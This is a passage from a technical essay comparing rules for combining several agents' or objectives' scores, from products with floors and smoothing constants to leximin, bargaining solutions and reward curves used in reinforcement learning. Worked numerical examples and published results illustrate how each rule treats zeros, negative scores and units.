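| 1 | 81 | 1 | 100 | 8 |

With a floor, P's product is 81δ, so P beats Q once δ exceeds 1/81, or about 0.0123. With an added constant, P wins if (9 + ℓ)² × ℓ exceeds (1 + ℓ)³, which happens once ℓ is above about 0.0128. If δ and ℓ are both 0.0125, P wins with the floor but Q wins with the added constant.

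Programmers sometimes add a number like 10⁻⁸ only to stop the logarithm from failing at zero. This leaves the veto almost intact. With a floor of 10⁻⁸, the first two sub-agents would each need more than 10,000 to make up for the third one's zero, compared with more than 100 each with a floor of 10⁻⁴.

A floor also lets a small weight limit a sub-agent's influence, whereas without a floor a zero cancels everything however small the sub-agent's weight w is. If the floor is δ, a zero multiplies the result by δ^w. For δ = 10⁻⁴, this factor is about 0.05 at a weight of 1/3, 0.4 at 0.1 and 0.99 at 0.001. One person at zero in an equally weighted group of 1,000 therefore lowers the group's score by about 1 percent, compared with that person scoring 1.

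The two repairs differ most when the constant is large. A floor above every score makes all options tie. A large smoothing constant makes the rule behave like a sum, which we can see by multiplying out the products for X = (10, 2) and Y = (5, 5):

(10 + ℓ)(2 + ℓ) = 20 + 12ℓ + ℓ²

(5 + ℓ)(5 + ℓ) = 25 + 10ℓ + ℓ²

The first terms are the ordinary products, and ℓ multiplies the ordinary sums. Y wins while ℓ is below 2.5, and X wins above that. With n sub-agents and a large ℓ, the largest term is ℓⁿ, which is the same for every option, and the next is ℓⁿ⁻¹ times the sum. The option with the largest sum therefore wins once ℓ is large enough, and the choice of ℓ sets how closely the ranking follows the product or the sum.

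### What the repairs cost

Under a floor, all scores below δ count the same. The option (9, 9, −100) ties with (9, 9, 0), although the third sub-agent is far worse off in the first. If everyone is below the floor, the weak Pareto principle fails, because (−1, −1, −1) ties with (−9, −9, −9). But when some scores are negative, the plain product can rank an option above another that is better for everyone. With a floor, two such options can tie, but the worse one never ranks higher.

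Adding a smoothing constant ℓ keeps the differences between low scores, so it satisfies the strong Pareto principle as long as every score is above −ℓ. If a score falls below −ℓ, the reversals return. With ℓ = 1, the option (9, 9, −2) gets 10 × 10 × (−1) = −100 and (1, 1, −2) gets 2 × 2 × (−1) = −4, so the second ranks higher even though nobody prefers it.

Adding ℓ to every score is the same calculation as lowering every baseline by ℓ. But a baseline such as "no agreement" has a meaning we can argue about, while a constant picked to avoid zeros usually doesn't.

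A fixed constant also breaks scale invariance. With a floor of 0.02, P beats Q by 1.62 to 1. If we double the third sub-agent's scores, Q becomes (1, 1, 2) and wins by 2 to 1.62, because P's zero stays zero and is again replaced by 0.02. As shown earlier, a rule that multiplies positive scores, ignores units and satisfies the strong Pareto principle has to rank Q above P, so any rule that ranks P above Q must give up at least one of these properties.

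We can make the units irrelevant by first normalising the scores, for instance by dividing each sub-agent's scores by its highest available score, but the result then depends on which options are on the list. P becomes (1, 1, 0) and Q becomes (1/9, 1/9, 1). With a floor of 0.01, Q wins by about 0.012 to 0.01. If we add a third option, (0, 0, 2), the third sub-agent's highest score becomes 2, so its normalised score for Q falls to 1/2 and Q's product falls to about 0.006. P now wins with 0.01, while the new option gets only 0.0001. Adding an option that the third sub-agent likes more than Q therefore leaves it with P, which it scores at zero.

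### A constant worth one favourite

For *public goods*, which many people can enjoy at once, researchers have derived a size for the constant from a standard of fairness. The opening example in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (Fain, Munagala and Shah, 2018) comes from a ballot in Durham, North Carolina, which asked about a school, a library, a college and a museum. Suppose the city can pay for two of them. Of 100 voters, 51 want the school and the library, 45 want the college and the museum, and each of the other four pairs has one supporter. A voter gets 1 for each funded project they wanted.

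Whichever pair the city funds, whoever wanted the other two projects gets nothing, so every product is zero and the plain product can't rank the pairs. The school and the library have the highest sum, 106, but leave 45 people with nothing. A mixed pair, such as the school and the college, has a sum of 100 and leaves one person with nothing. Under the smoothed rule, which adds 1 to each utility and sums the logarithms, this compromise beats the school and the library by 69.0 to 58.8.

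Counting people first and then multiplying, as Caragiannis and colleagues proposed, would also select a mixed pair, but that method does badly in a second example from Fain and colleagues. The example has m issues, with two alternatives each, and 2m people. With m = 10, the first ten people each care about a different single issue and get 1 if it goes their way. On every issue, the other ten all get 1 from the second alternative and 0.1 from the first, which is the one wanted by the person who cares only about that issue.

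Choosing the first alternative everywhere gives all 20 people a utility of 1. The product rule must select that choice, because any other gives at least one individualist a utility of zero and so makes the whole product zero. Choosing the second alternative everywhere would give each of the ten people who agree a utility of 10.

| | Everyone gets 1 | Half get 10, half get 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 20 | 100 |
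| Product | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of log(1 + u) | 13.9 | 24.0 |

With ℓ = 1, the smoothed rule sides with the ten who agree on all the issues. Smaller constants lead to outcomes in between:

| ℓ | Issues that go to the ten who agree | Utility of each of the ten | Individualists with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 3.7 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7.3 | 7 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

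To say which of these outcomes is fair, Fain and colleagues use the *core*, a standard that protects groups as well as individuals. A group S out of n people can *block* an outcome c if it can point to another outcome c′ in which

(|S|/n) × uᵢ(c′) ≥ uᵢ(c)

for every member i, with a strict inequality for at least one. Here |S| is the number of people in the group. Half the population can thus claim half of what it could get if it decided everything. An outcome is in the core if no group can block it. For groups of one, this means that everyone gets at least 1/n of the most they could get. For the group of all n people, it means that the outcome is efficient.

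When everyone gets 1 in the example, no single person can complain, because a twentieth of 10 is only 0.5. But the ten who agree make up half the population and could get 10 each, so they can claim 5 each and block the outcome. With more issues, the gap grows without limit.

The core can be empty. If two people want opposite things and there is one decision to make, someone gets nothing and can block. Fain and colleagues therefore define an *approximate core*, in which a group can block only if its claims exceed what it has by some margin:

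(|S|/n) × uᵢ(c′) ≥ (1 + r) × uᵢ(c) + a.

The number r allows a proportional shortfall and a allows an absolute one. Utilities are normalised so that each person's favourite single item is worth 1, so the standard doesn't depend on the units used. An allowance of a = 2 is then worth twice as much as that person's favourite item.

The product itself is not to blame for the failure in the example. If people can divide every issue, or settle it by lottery, the outcome with the highest product is always in the core. At that outcome c, a small step towards any other outcome d can't raise the sum of the logarithms. It follows that

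u₁(d)/u₁(c) + … + uₙ(d)/uₙ(c) ≤ n.

If a group could block c with d, each member's ratio would be at least n/|S| and one would be higher, so the group's ratios alone would add up to more than n. In the example, the best lottery gives each individualist a 5/9 chance of winning their issue, and gives the ten who agree an expected utility of exactly 5, the amount they can claim. The problem arises because each issue must be decided one way or the other, which creates utilities of zero that make the whole product zero.

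### Why one is enough, and when it isn't

For indivisible outcomes, Fain and colleagues prove that maximising the sum of log(1 + uᵢ) satisfies the approximate core with r = 0 and a = 2, provided the feasible outcomes form a *matroid*. This condition covers choosing one alternative per issue, electing a committee of fixed size, and giving each of several goods to one person. The proof needs only one property of matroids, which is that we can pair up the items of any two feasible outcomes so that swapping any one item for its partner gives another feasible outcome.

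Suppose a group could block the best smoothed outcome c by pointing to c′, even with the allowance of 2. We first remove one item at a time from c, putting each back before removing the next, and add up the drops in the smoothed score. Each person accounts for at most 1 of the total, so it is at most n. We then fill each gap with the removed item's partner from c′ and add up the rises. The group members alone contribute at least the sum of uᵢ(c′)/(uᵢ(c) + 2), which is more than n if they can block. The total rise therefore exceeds the total drop, so at least one swap would improve the score, which is impossible because c already has the highest score.

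The constant matters in the first step. Without it, removing the only item someone values would lower the sum of logarithms without limit. Because no item is worth more than 1, adding 1 ensures that removing an item lowers a person's logarithm by at most that item's share of the person's utility.

Finding the outcome with the highest smoothed score is computationally hard, but Fain and colleagues show that making one worthwhile swap at a time gets arbitrarily close to the same guarantee in reasonable time. They also show that no method can guarantee an allowance below 1. The smoothed rule achieves an allowance of 1 when the items are private goods, but it is not known whether this is always possible for other items.

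Smoothing also fixes the inheritance example, in which Carol lost almost everything because Ben slightly liked the piano. If values are scaled so that each person's favourite item is worth 1, the piano is worth 0.0001 to Ben and the lamp is worth 0.01 to Carol. The smoothed product is about 2.02 if Ben gets the piano and 4.02 if Carol keeps both the piano and the lamp, so Carol keeps the piano. Nobody has to decide how small a liking must be to count as zero.

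In exchange, the smoothed rule gives up envy-freeness up to one good. Suppose Ann and Dana each value a ring at 10 and each of four coins at 1, while Ben values only the coins, at 1 each. The product rule gives one woman the ring, and gives the other woman and Ben two coins each. After normalisation, a coin is worth 0.1 to the women and 1 to Ben, so with ℓ = 1 the smoothed rule gives Ben all four. The woman without the ring gets nothing and would still envy Ben if he lost any one coin.

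The individualists in the voting example have a similar complaint. Fain and colleagues argue that siding with the ten who agree is fairer, because the others can't agree on what they want. But the individualists don't disagree with each other, since each cares about a different issue. They lose because the standard measures its allowance in favourite items. Someone who wants only one thing can never claim more than 1, so an allowance of 2 leaves that person unprotected.

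The right constant also depends on the constraints. Suppose the items are possible pairs, such as tennis partners, and nobody can be in more than one pair. Adding a pair can then break up two others, and the proof needs a larger constant. With r = 1, Fain and colleagues use ℓ = 5 and guarantee a = 14. With r = 0.1, they need ℓ = 41 and guarantee a = 68.

No fixed constant works for budgets. Fain and colleagues prove this for *packing constraints*, where each item uses up part of a limited resource. Their construction works for any constant ℓ, and the following example covers every ℓ up to 100. A town of 7,646 people has $100 million to spend. It can choose from 100 large projects, which cost $1 million each and are worth 1 to every resident, and 100 million tiny projects, which cost $1 each and are each worth 1 to only one resident and nothing to the others.

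With ℓ = 1, the smoothed rule pays for all the large projects, because replacing one of them with a million tiny ones would raise the single resident's logarithm by about 9 but lower the others' by 0.01 each, or about 76 in total. The resident therefore gets 100. One 7,646th of what she could get from the whole budget is about 13,000, so she can block the outcome even with a large allowance. With a higher ℓ, the same problem arises in a town with a larger budget.

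Fain and colleagues note that ℓ might be chosen separately for each case, but they see no easy way to do it. For packing constraints they use a different method. They start from the outcome that maximises the plain product when projects are divisible, and blend in a little of another outcome that gives everyone a reasonable fraction of their maximum. Then they select each project at random, with a probability just below its share in the blend. If no single project uses much of the budget, the allowance this method needs grows only about logarithmically with the size of the problem.

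Kell and Sun (2022), in *Approximations for Allocating Indivisible Items with Concave-Additive Valuations*, use smoothing for a different reason, to make the product easier to compute. When people have unequal weights, the best fast method they knew of for the plain product could fall short of the maximum by a factor that grows with the number of people. They scale each person's favourite item to 1 and add a constant between 0 and 1, as though everyone began with part of a copy of that item. With a constant of 1, their method finds an allocation whose weighted geometric mean is within about 6 percent of the best. The guarantee weakens as the constant shrinks, and by their formula the possible error factor is about 15 times as large at 0.01 as at 1. The guarantee applies to the smoothed scores, so an allocation that meets it can still leave someone with nothing.

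### Floors in training on several rewards

Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning score its outputs and adjust it to produce more of the high-scoring ones. If they have several objectives, they need to combine the scores. Two systems from 2026 use a geometric mean.

*OneTrans-GSR* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at ByteDance that chooses and orders the products, videos, livestreams and adverts that shoppers see. For each request during training, the model generates 32 lists. Other models score each list for clicks, orders, sales value and the chance that a buyer will buy again within 14 days. For each objective, the system rescales the scores so that the best list gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It then raises any score below 0.0001 to 0.0001 and takes a weighted geometric mean of each list's scores.

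This rescaling gives a zero to the worst list on each objective where the lists differ, even if that list is almost as good as the rest. The floor then determines how much that zero lowers the list's overall score. The developers tuned the weights but don't report them. If all four weights were 1/4, a list with the worst click score and the best score on everything else would get 0.0001^(1/4) = 0.1, the same as a list that scored 0.1 on all four objectives. A floor of 0.01 would give it about 0.32, and a floor of 10⁻⁸ would give it 0.01.

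The penalty also depends on the other lists in the group. Suppose the click scores range from 1.00 to 1.01, so the list with 1.00 gets the floor value. If the model proposes one more list with a click score of 0.5, the rescaled score of the list with 1.00 rises to 0.98, and its reward rises from 0.1 to 0.995.

Cheng and colleagues compared their method with three others: GRPO, which compares the total rewards of outputs for the same request; GDPO, which standardises each reward before combining them; and a hybrid-reward method called HERO. The figures are estimated gains over the lists that the previous system had shown:

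| Method | Clicks | Orders | Sales value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean with a floor | 7.7% | 31.3% | 28.7% |
| GRPO | 7.5% | 26.1% | 20.6% |
| GDPO | 14.9% | 25.2% | 10.5% |
| HERO | 7.7% | 24.9% | 13.1% |

The geometric mean did best on orders and sales value, and GDPO did best on clicks. But the results cover only three days, and the day-to-day standard deviation for sales value was 6 to 11 percentage points, so Cheng and colleagues don't claim that the ranking is statistically significant. The scores also come from the same models that supplied the rewards in training, and such scores can be misleading. In a test with real shoppers, one version of the system had a higher estimated gain in sales value than another (33.7% against 28.7%) but a lower actual gain in sales per user (1.41% against 2.63%).

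The full system raised sales per user by 2.63% and the repurchase rate by 2.03% in that test. The test replaced the entire earlier system, so these gains can't be credited to the geometric mean. Cheng and colleagues report no test of the floor's size.

*C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to modify drug molecules, improving the properties that fall short, such as toxicity, while keeping the others within a tolerance. It uses a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that approaches 0 and 1 without reaching either, instead of a floor. A property scores 0.5 when it has improved by the required margin. With a steepness of 5 divided by that margin, it scores about 0.007 if it hasn't changed and 0.993 if it has improved by twice the margin. Like Harrington's desirability curves, the sigmoid still gives a bad result a higher score than a worse one.

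They then take the geometric mean of the scores. Suppose one molecule improves two properties by twice the margin but leaves a third unchanged, while another improves all three by exactly the margin. The first has the higher ordinary average (0.66 to 0.5), but the second has the higher geometric mean (0.5 to 0.19).

A second version of the system first compares each property of a molecule with the average for all the molecules that the model proposed for the same task. A molecule that is below average on a property gets a negative score for it, so the geometric mean is undefined. Gao and colleagues instead use a *soft minimum*, −log(e^(−A₁) + … + e^(−Aₙ)), where the A's are the relative scores. It accepts any number and depends mostly on the lowest score.

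They tested these choices on five tasks, starting from a model that succeeded on 33.7% of the molecules. Success means improving every deficient property by its margin while keeping the others within tolerance.

| Training method | Ordinary average | Geometric mean or soft minimum | The same, with sigmoid scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine scores, then compare molecules (geometric mean) | 24.2% | 39.7% | 48.9% |
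| Compare molecules, then combine scores (soft minimum) | 9.5% | 37.3% | 47.0% |

Training on the ordinary average made the model worse than before. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the model optimizing the easy properties at the expense of the rest. The molecules' average similarity to the originals also fell from 0.58 to 0.35 in the first version, and using the geometric mean restored it to 0.58.

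These differences are much larger than ByteDance's, but the measure of success favours the winners. A molecule counts only if it meets every requirement, so a rule that penalises the weakest property matches that measure more closely than an average does. The paper's main text also describes a geometric mean and a soft minimum, but its appendix on implementation describes weighted sums for both versions. The comparison supports the geometric mean only if Gao and colleagues ran what the main text describes.

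The system has no explicit floor, but the steepness of the sigmoid has a similar effect because it determines how close to zero an unchanged property scores. Halving the steepness would raise that score from 0.007 to 0.076, and the overall score of the molecule with one unchanged property from 0.19 to about 0.40. Gao and colleagues compared training with and without the sigmoid, but did not compare different degrees of steepness.

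## Which other rules protect the worst-off without a veto?

Floors and added constants change the scores but still multiply them. We can also remove the veto by replacing the product with a different rule. Economists, decision analysts and machine-learning researchers have proposed several, which we can compare on P = (9, 9, 0), Q = (1, 1, 1), R = (0, 0, 0) and N = (9, 9, −1).

Weymark and Tsui proved that when scores can be zero, no continuous ranking based on the scores alone can both ignore their units and satisfy the strong Pareto principle. A replacement that keeps continuity and strong Pareto must therefore depend on the units.

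Under most of the rules below, changing the units in which utility is measured can change the ranking. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and relative utilitarianism avoid this by also using information about which other outcomes are possible.

### Square roots and exponentials

The smallest change is to use a power mean with p between 0 and 1, which has no veto. At p = 1/2, as shown earlier, P gets 4, Q gets 1 and R gets 0. But the ranking depends on the units of each sub-agent's scores. If we multiply the third sub-agent's scores by 16, Q becomes (1, 1, 16) and ties with P, because the square roots of the scores add up to 6 for both.

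N has no score under this rule, since −1 has no real square root. We could take the root of 1 and then restore the minus sign, which places N between P and Q. But this version doesn't protect the worst-off below zero. A fall from 0 to −1 lowers the score by 1, while a fall from −100 to −101 lowers it by only about 0.05. Between (0, −4) and (−2, −2), the rule would choose the first and put the whole burden on one sub-agent.

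A sum of exponentials handles negative scores better. It replaces each score u with −exp(−au), where a is a positive number the designer picks, and adds the results. All totals are negative, and the option with the total closest to zero wins.

| a | P | Q | R | N | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.81 | −2.71 | −3 | −1.92 | P, N, Q, R |
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.10 | −3 | −2.72 | P, Q, N, R |
| 2 | −1.00 | −0.41 | −3 | −7.39 | Q, P, R, N |

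When a is small, the curve is almost straight over this range, so the order is the same as for the ordinary sum. Q overtakes P when a passes about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3. As a grows further, the lowest score comes to determine the order.

Nothing special happens at a score of zero. Adding the same number to every sub-agent's scores multiplies all the totals by the same factor, so the order doesn't change. But adding a positive number to only one sub-agent's scores reduces its weight, so we still have to compare levels across sub-agents, and we have to compare units too. For example, at a = 1, doubling the third sub-agent's scores changes Q to (1, 1, 2), with a total of −0.87, and Q then beats P.

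The curve caps each score's contribution to the total at zero. At a = 2, P's total would stay below −1 even if the first two sub-agents got a billion each, so P could never beat Q. The third sub-agent can therefore block P without having a formal veto. However, a single member can't do this in a large enough group. If 999 members get 9 and one gets 0, that option beats a score of 1 for everyone until a reaches about 6.9.

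### Leximin

*Leximin* compares the lowest scores of two options and prefers the option with the higher one. If these are equal, it compares the second-lowest scores, and so on. Sorted from lowest to highest, the scores are (1, 1, 1) for Q, (0, 9, 9) for P, (0, 0, 0) for R and (−1, 9, 9) for N, so leximin ranks them Q, P, R, N from best to worst. Leximin accepts any scores. It also satisfies the strong Pareto principle, which the plain minimum violates by tying P with R.

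Leximin removes only part of the veto. P no longer ties with R, but it still ranks below every option that gives everyone a positive score, even (0.001, 0.001, 0.001). The worst-off sub-agent has the same power at every other level of welfare, so (9, 9, 5) loses to (5.001, 5.001, 5.001). Leximin also isn't continuous, because (e, e, e) beats P for every positive e but loses at e = 0, where it becomes R.

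A change of units can't put P above Q under leximin, because P's lowest score stays at zero. Such a change can reverse other comparisons, as it did for X = (10, 2) and Y = (5, 5) under the minimum. But leximin needs less information about the sub-agents than a sum does. We have to know who is worse off but not by how much, so cubing everyone's scores wouldn't change how the options rank.

### Measuring each sub-agent against its own best

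Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a bargaining solution in 1975 that doesn't depend on the units of each party's scores. It first finds the most that each party could gain over the baseline without anyone falling below it. It then chooses the best outcome in which each party gets the same fraction of its own maximum gain. Multiplying a party's scores by 100 also multiplies its maximum gain by 100, so the fractions stay the same.

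Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's independence axiom with a monotonicity axiom. Suppose two people can choose (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) or any lottery between these, and they get (0, 0) if they don't agree. Both the product rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution select (0.75, 0.75). Now add the option (1, 0.7). Whatever utility the first person gets, the second can now get at least as much as before, and usually more. Yet the product rule now selects (1, 0.7), which makes the second person worse off. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects about (0.77, 0.77).

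If the options are P, Q, R and lotteries between them, the sub-agents' maximum utilities are 9, 9 and 1. A lottery with a 9/17 chance of Q, and P otherwise, gives each sub-agent 9/17 of its maximum, or expected utilities of about (4.76, 4.76, 0.53). The product rule gives Q a chance of only 3/8, which leaves the third sub-agent with an expected utility of 0.375.

Without lotteries, equal fractions may be impossible, so we choose the option with the highest minimum fraction. The minimum is 1/9 for Q and 0 for both P and R, so P and R tie again. With three or more parties, equal fractions can be a bad aim even with lotteries. Suppose the options are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 0) and lotteries between them. The third party always gets as much as the other two combined, so the only way to give all three the same fraction is to give them nothing. Maximising the lowest fraction gives (1/2, 1/2,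 1), which is much better. In general we also need to break ties as leximin does, by comparing the next-lowest fractions.

*Relative utilitarianism* rescales each sub-agent's utilities so that its worst outcome gets 0 and its best gets 1, then adds them. If P, Q and R are the only possible outcomes, their totals are 2, about 1.22 and 0. If N is also possible, the third sub-agent's utilities range from −1 to 1 before rescaling, and the ranking becomes P (2.5), N (2), Q (1.22), R (0.5).

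This rule is scale-invariant and has no veto, but it protects the worst-off poorly. Each sub-agent can contribute at most 1, so two sub-agents with a lot at stake on their own scales can always outweigh a third. With only two options, the rule is a majority vote, because everyone who isn't indifferent gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other. It would choose (9, 9, 0) over (8.9, 8.9, 9) by two votes to one, even though the first two gain only 0.1 each and the third loses 9.

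We can avoid that result by taking each person's best and worst outcomes from everything that could conceivably happen, instead of from the options on the list. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) fixes the scale this way. Brandl describes the rescaling as a stance on how to compare people, in which the step from worst to best matters equally for everyone. That is easy to dispute, because someone who would be fairly content whatever happened gets the same total weight as someone whose worst outcome is torture.

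However, Brandl reports that Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived the rule from axioms in 1999. They used a monotonicity condition and a weaker form of Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's condition lets a group use only the order in which each member ranks the options. Suppose Alice gives three actions utilities of 1, 0 and x, and Bob gives them 0, 1 and x. It seems sensible to choose the third action if x is close to 1 and avoid it if x is close to 0, but the members' rankings are the same in both cases. The weaker condition lets the group take x into account.

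Brandl proves that when people disagree about probabilities as well as values, a similar set of axioms requires averaging their beliefs and adding their rescaled utilities. This can conflict with the Pareto principle. In a version of his example, a bet pays a prize that only Ann wants if it rains, and a prize that only Bill wants if it doesn't. Ann thinks rain is 90% likely and Bill thinks it is 10% likely, so each values the bet at 0.9. A third prize is worth 0.9 to Ann and 0.8 to Bill, whatever the weather. Ann is indifferent and Bill prefers the bet, so the Pareto principle favors the bet. But the averaged chance of rain is 50%, so the group values the bet at 1 and the third prize at 1.7. Brandl accepts this conflict, since Ann and Bill like the bet only because they have opposite forecasts.

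### A product in which zero counts as one

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book on decisions with several objectives contains a multiplicative formula without a veto. Each score uᵢ runs from 0 at its worst to 1 at its best, and the overall utility u satisfies

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁) × (1 + Kk₂u₂) × … × (1 + Kkₙuₙ).

If uᵢ is zero, its factor is 1 + K × kᵢ × 0 = 1. Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so a zero adds no value but doesn't cancel the other scores. With two sub-agents, the formula expands to

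u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + Kk₁k₂u₁u₂,

and if u₂ is zero, k₁u₁ is left.

The constant kᵢ is the overall utility when sub-agent i gets its best score and all the others get their worst. The k's determine K, because u must equal 1 when every score is 1. If the k's add to 1, K is zero and the rule is a weighted sum. If they add to less than 1, K is positive, and a high score for one sub-agent is worth more when the others also score well.

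To apply this to our options, we divide all scores by 9. P becomes (1, 1, 0) and Q becomes (1/9, 1/9, 1/9).

| k for each sub-agent | K | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.111 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 0.354 | 0.039 |
| 0.01 | 846 | 0.105 | 0.0075 |
| towards 0 | towards infinity | 0 | 0.0014 |

The pure product is the limit in the last row. With two sub-agents and k for each, K equals (1 − 2k)/k². As k approaches zero, the two separate terms vanish and Kk² approaches 1, which leaves u₁ × u₂. With three sub-agents, Q ranks above P only when k is below about two millionths. Someone who ranks Q above P by this formula must therefore think an outcome with one sub-agent at 9 and the others at 0 is worth less than about two millionths of (9, 9, 9).

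The formula also gives a meaning to the constants in smoothed products. Dividing each factor by Kkᵢ turns it into uᵢ + 1/(Kkᵢ), so for positive K the rule ranks options exactly as a product with a constant added to each score does. Adding 1 to scores between 0 and 9 is the same as setting k to 9/999, or about 0.9%. We can test this constant by asking whether an outcome of (9, 0, 0) is as good as a 0.9% chance of (9, 9, 9) and (0, 0, 0) otherwise. Any added constant fails once a score falls below −1/(Kkᵢ), because the factor becomes negative.

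*Multiplicative Utility Functions* (Keeney, 1974) gives conditions under which a person's utility must be either multiplicative or additive. Each condition concerns only trade-offs between two attributes or lotteries over one, so a decision-maker can realistically check them. *Multi-Attribute Decision-Making in Individual and Social Choice* (Bossert and Peters, 1998) shows when the formula reduces to the pure product. Besides a similar independence condition, this result requires that the worst level of one attribute make the whole outcome as bad as possible, whatever the levels of the others. For all but one of the remaining attributes, the worst level has to do this only when certain others are at a good level. A veto is appropriate in cases like this, such as vaccine without refrigeration.

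A group can use the same formula with its members' utilities as the scores. *Group Decision Making Using Cardinal Social Welfare Functions* (Keeney and Kirkwood, 1975) proves that if a group's utility function meets certain conditions, it must take one of a few special forms. With the multiplicative form, the group can care about whether people end up equal. Suppose two people can each win or lose, and k is 0.25 for both, which makes K equal to 8. The group's utility is then 1 if both win, 0.25 if one does and 0 if neither does. Like the expectation of the product, this rule favours a coin flip that makes both people win or both lose over one that makes exactly one of them win. The group values the first at 0.5 and the second at 0.25.

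By Harsanyi's theorem, a group with such preferences can't respect the Pareto principle for lotteries. For example, it would choose a 40% chance that both people win over a coin toss to decide which one wins, because it values the first at 0.4 and the second at 0.25. Both people would prefer the toss, which gives each of them a 50% chance of winning.

### Curves for several rewards

In machine learning, the sub-agents are often rewards for different objectives, and many of these can be negative. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested curves meant to avoid large losses on any objective without ignoring gains. Their best one, *split-function exp-log loss aversion* (SFELLA), replaces each score u with

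ln(u + 1) if u is above zero, and 1 − exp(−u) otherwise,

and adds up the results. Above zero, this is the smoothed product with a constant of 1. Below zero, it is the exponential curve with a = 1, moved up so that the two parts meet.

P gets 4.61, N gets 2.89, Q gets 2.08 and R gets 0. N beats Q, so a small loss for one sub-agent doesn't outweigh large gains for two others. But the penalty grows quickly as the loss gets larger. If the third score in N fell from −1 to −2, N's total would be −1.78, below R's.

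SFELLA uses a logarithm because the exponential curve has an upper limit. Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with MORE, an earlier rule that adds up −exp(−u), in a small simulated world where an agent had to collect food, drink and gold. Only the food and drink ran down. When they made gold 16 times as valuable as in their first test, the SFELLA agent spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting it, and the MORE agent spent about 40. The MORE agent's visits to the gold rose at first and then fell as gold became more valuable, because further gains added little to its score.

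Their main experiments used four simple grid worlds. In each, the agent received one reward for finishing a task and another, which they call the alignment reward, for not disturbing its surroundings. The researchers judged the agent by a separate measure that it didn't receive. In Breakable Bottles, the agent delivers bottles and may drop and break them. In Sokoban, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can quickly push the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, or take longer and push it somewhere it can be moved back from.

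They compared SFELLA with a plain sum and with a threshold rule, which first brings the alignment score up to a set level and then maximises the task reward. Each agent learned for 5,000 episodes, and they repeated every experiment 100 times. The average scores after learning were:

| World | Plain sum | Threshold rule | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 27.42 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 43.70 | 43.63 | 43.64 |
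| Doors | 25.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| Sokoban | −4.00 | 40.00 | 4.36 |

SFELLA also did better than the threshold rule during learning in every world except Sokoban. In Breakable Bottles, for example, SFELLA averaged 6.54 per episode and the threshold rule averaged 1.81. An agent that makes fewer mistakes while learning is useful if it has to learn in the real world.

In Sokoban, SFELLA's average of 4.36 is what we would expect if 19 of the 100 agents found the careful solution, worth 40, and the other 81 scored −4. Smith and colleagues raised this average by changing the units of the rewards. It rose to 40 when they multiplied the alignment reward by 10 or divided the task reward by 100, and to 32.52 when they divided the task reward by 10. Units also mattered in other worlds. In Breakable Bottles, for example, dividing the alignment reward by 100 lowered SFELLA's score after learning from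 36 to about 7.

The threshold rule also depends on units, because someone has to set the threshold. Its designers had already tuned it to these worlds. Smith and colleagues predicted that SFELLA would handle changes in reward scale better, but they report mixed evidence. They had designed the curve for scores mostly between −3 and 3, while the rewards in the four worlds varied much more widely. An earlier version, *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021), includes a scaling factor for each objective but leaves them all at 1.

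Strict rules also work poorly when there are many objectives. With dozens of objectives, almost any action is bad for at least one, so a rule that ranks actions only by their lowest score would mostly favor doing nothing. Smith and colleagues suggest that an agent ask a human for help when the curve rejects an action that the plain sum would have chosen and the agent has no other usable plan.

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar curve to the rewards used to train language models. The curve is based on the *Inada conditions*, which economists use to describe how people value a good such as bread. More bread is always better, but each extra piece adds less. The value of an extra piece approaches zero as someone's supply grows indefinitely, and rises without limit as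 it runs out.

The logarithm meets all four conditions, but it has the veto and can't handle negative rewards. The *Inada Reward Transformation* therefore uses a curve of this kind only above a threshold τ, and a straight line below it. With the settings that worked best in their tests, a reward r becomes

ln(r + 1) if r is above zero, and 2r otherwise.

Because of the added 1, an extra point just above zero is worth 1 instead of an unlimited amount, so the transformation lacks both the veto and the last Inada condition. Applied to all three scores, it gives P 4.61, N 2.61, Q 2.08 and R 0, the same order as SFELLA. The line is straight below zero, so the rule doesn't favour the worse-off among those below zero, and it ranks (−1, −9) and (−5, −5) equally.

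Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, with one reward for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They transformed only the harmlessness reward and compared the result with a model trained on the plain sum of the two. A larger model then judged pairs of answers. Excluding ties, it chose the new model's answer as more harmless 75% of the time and as more helpful 52% of the time. But 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, so the new model won only about 34% of all harmlessness comparisons and lost about 11%.

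They also tested the two halves of the curve separately:

| Curve for the harmlessness reward | Harmlessness wins | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins | Helpfulness ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logarithm above zero, double penalty below | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| logarithm above zero only | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| double penalty below zero only | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

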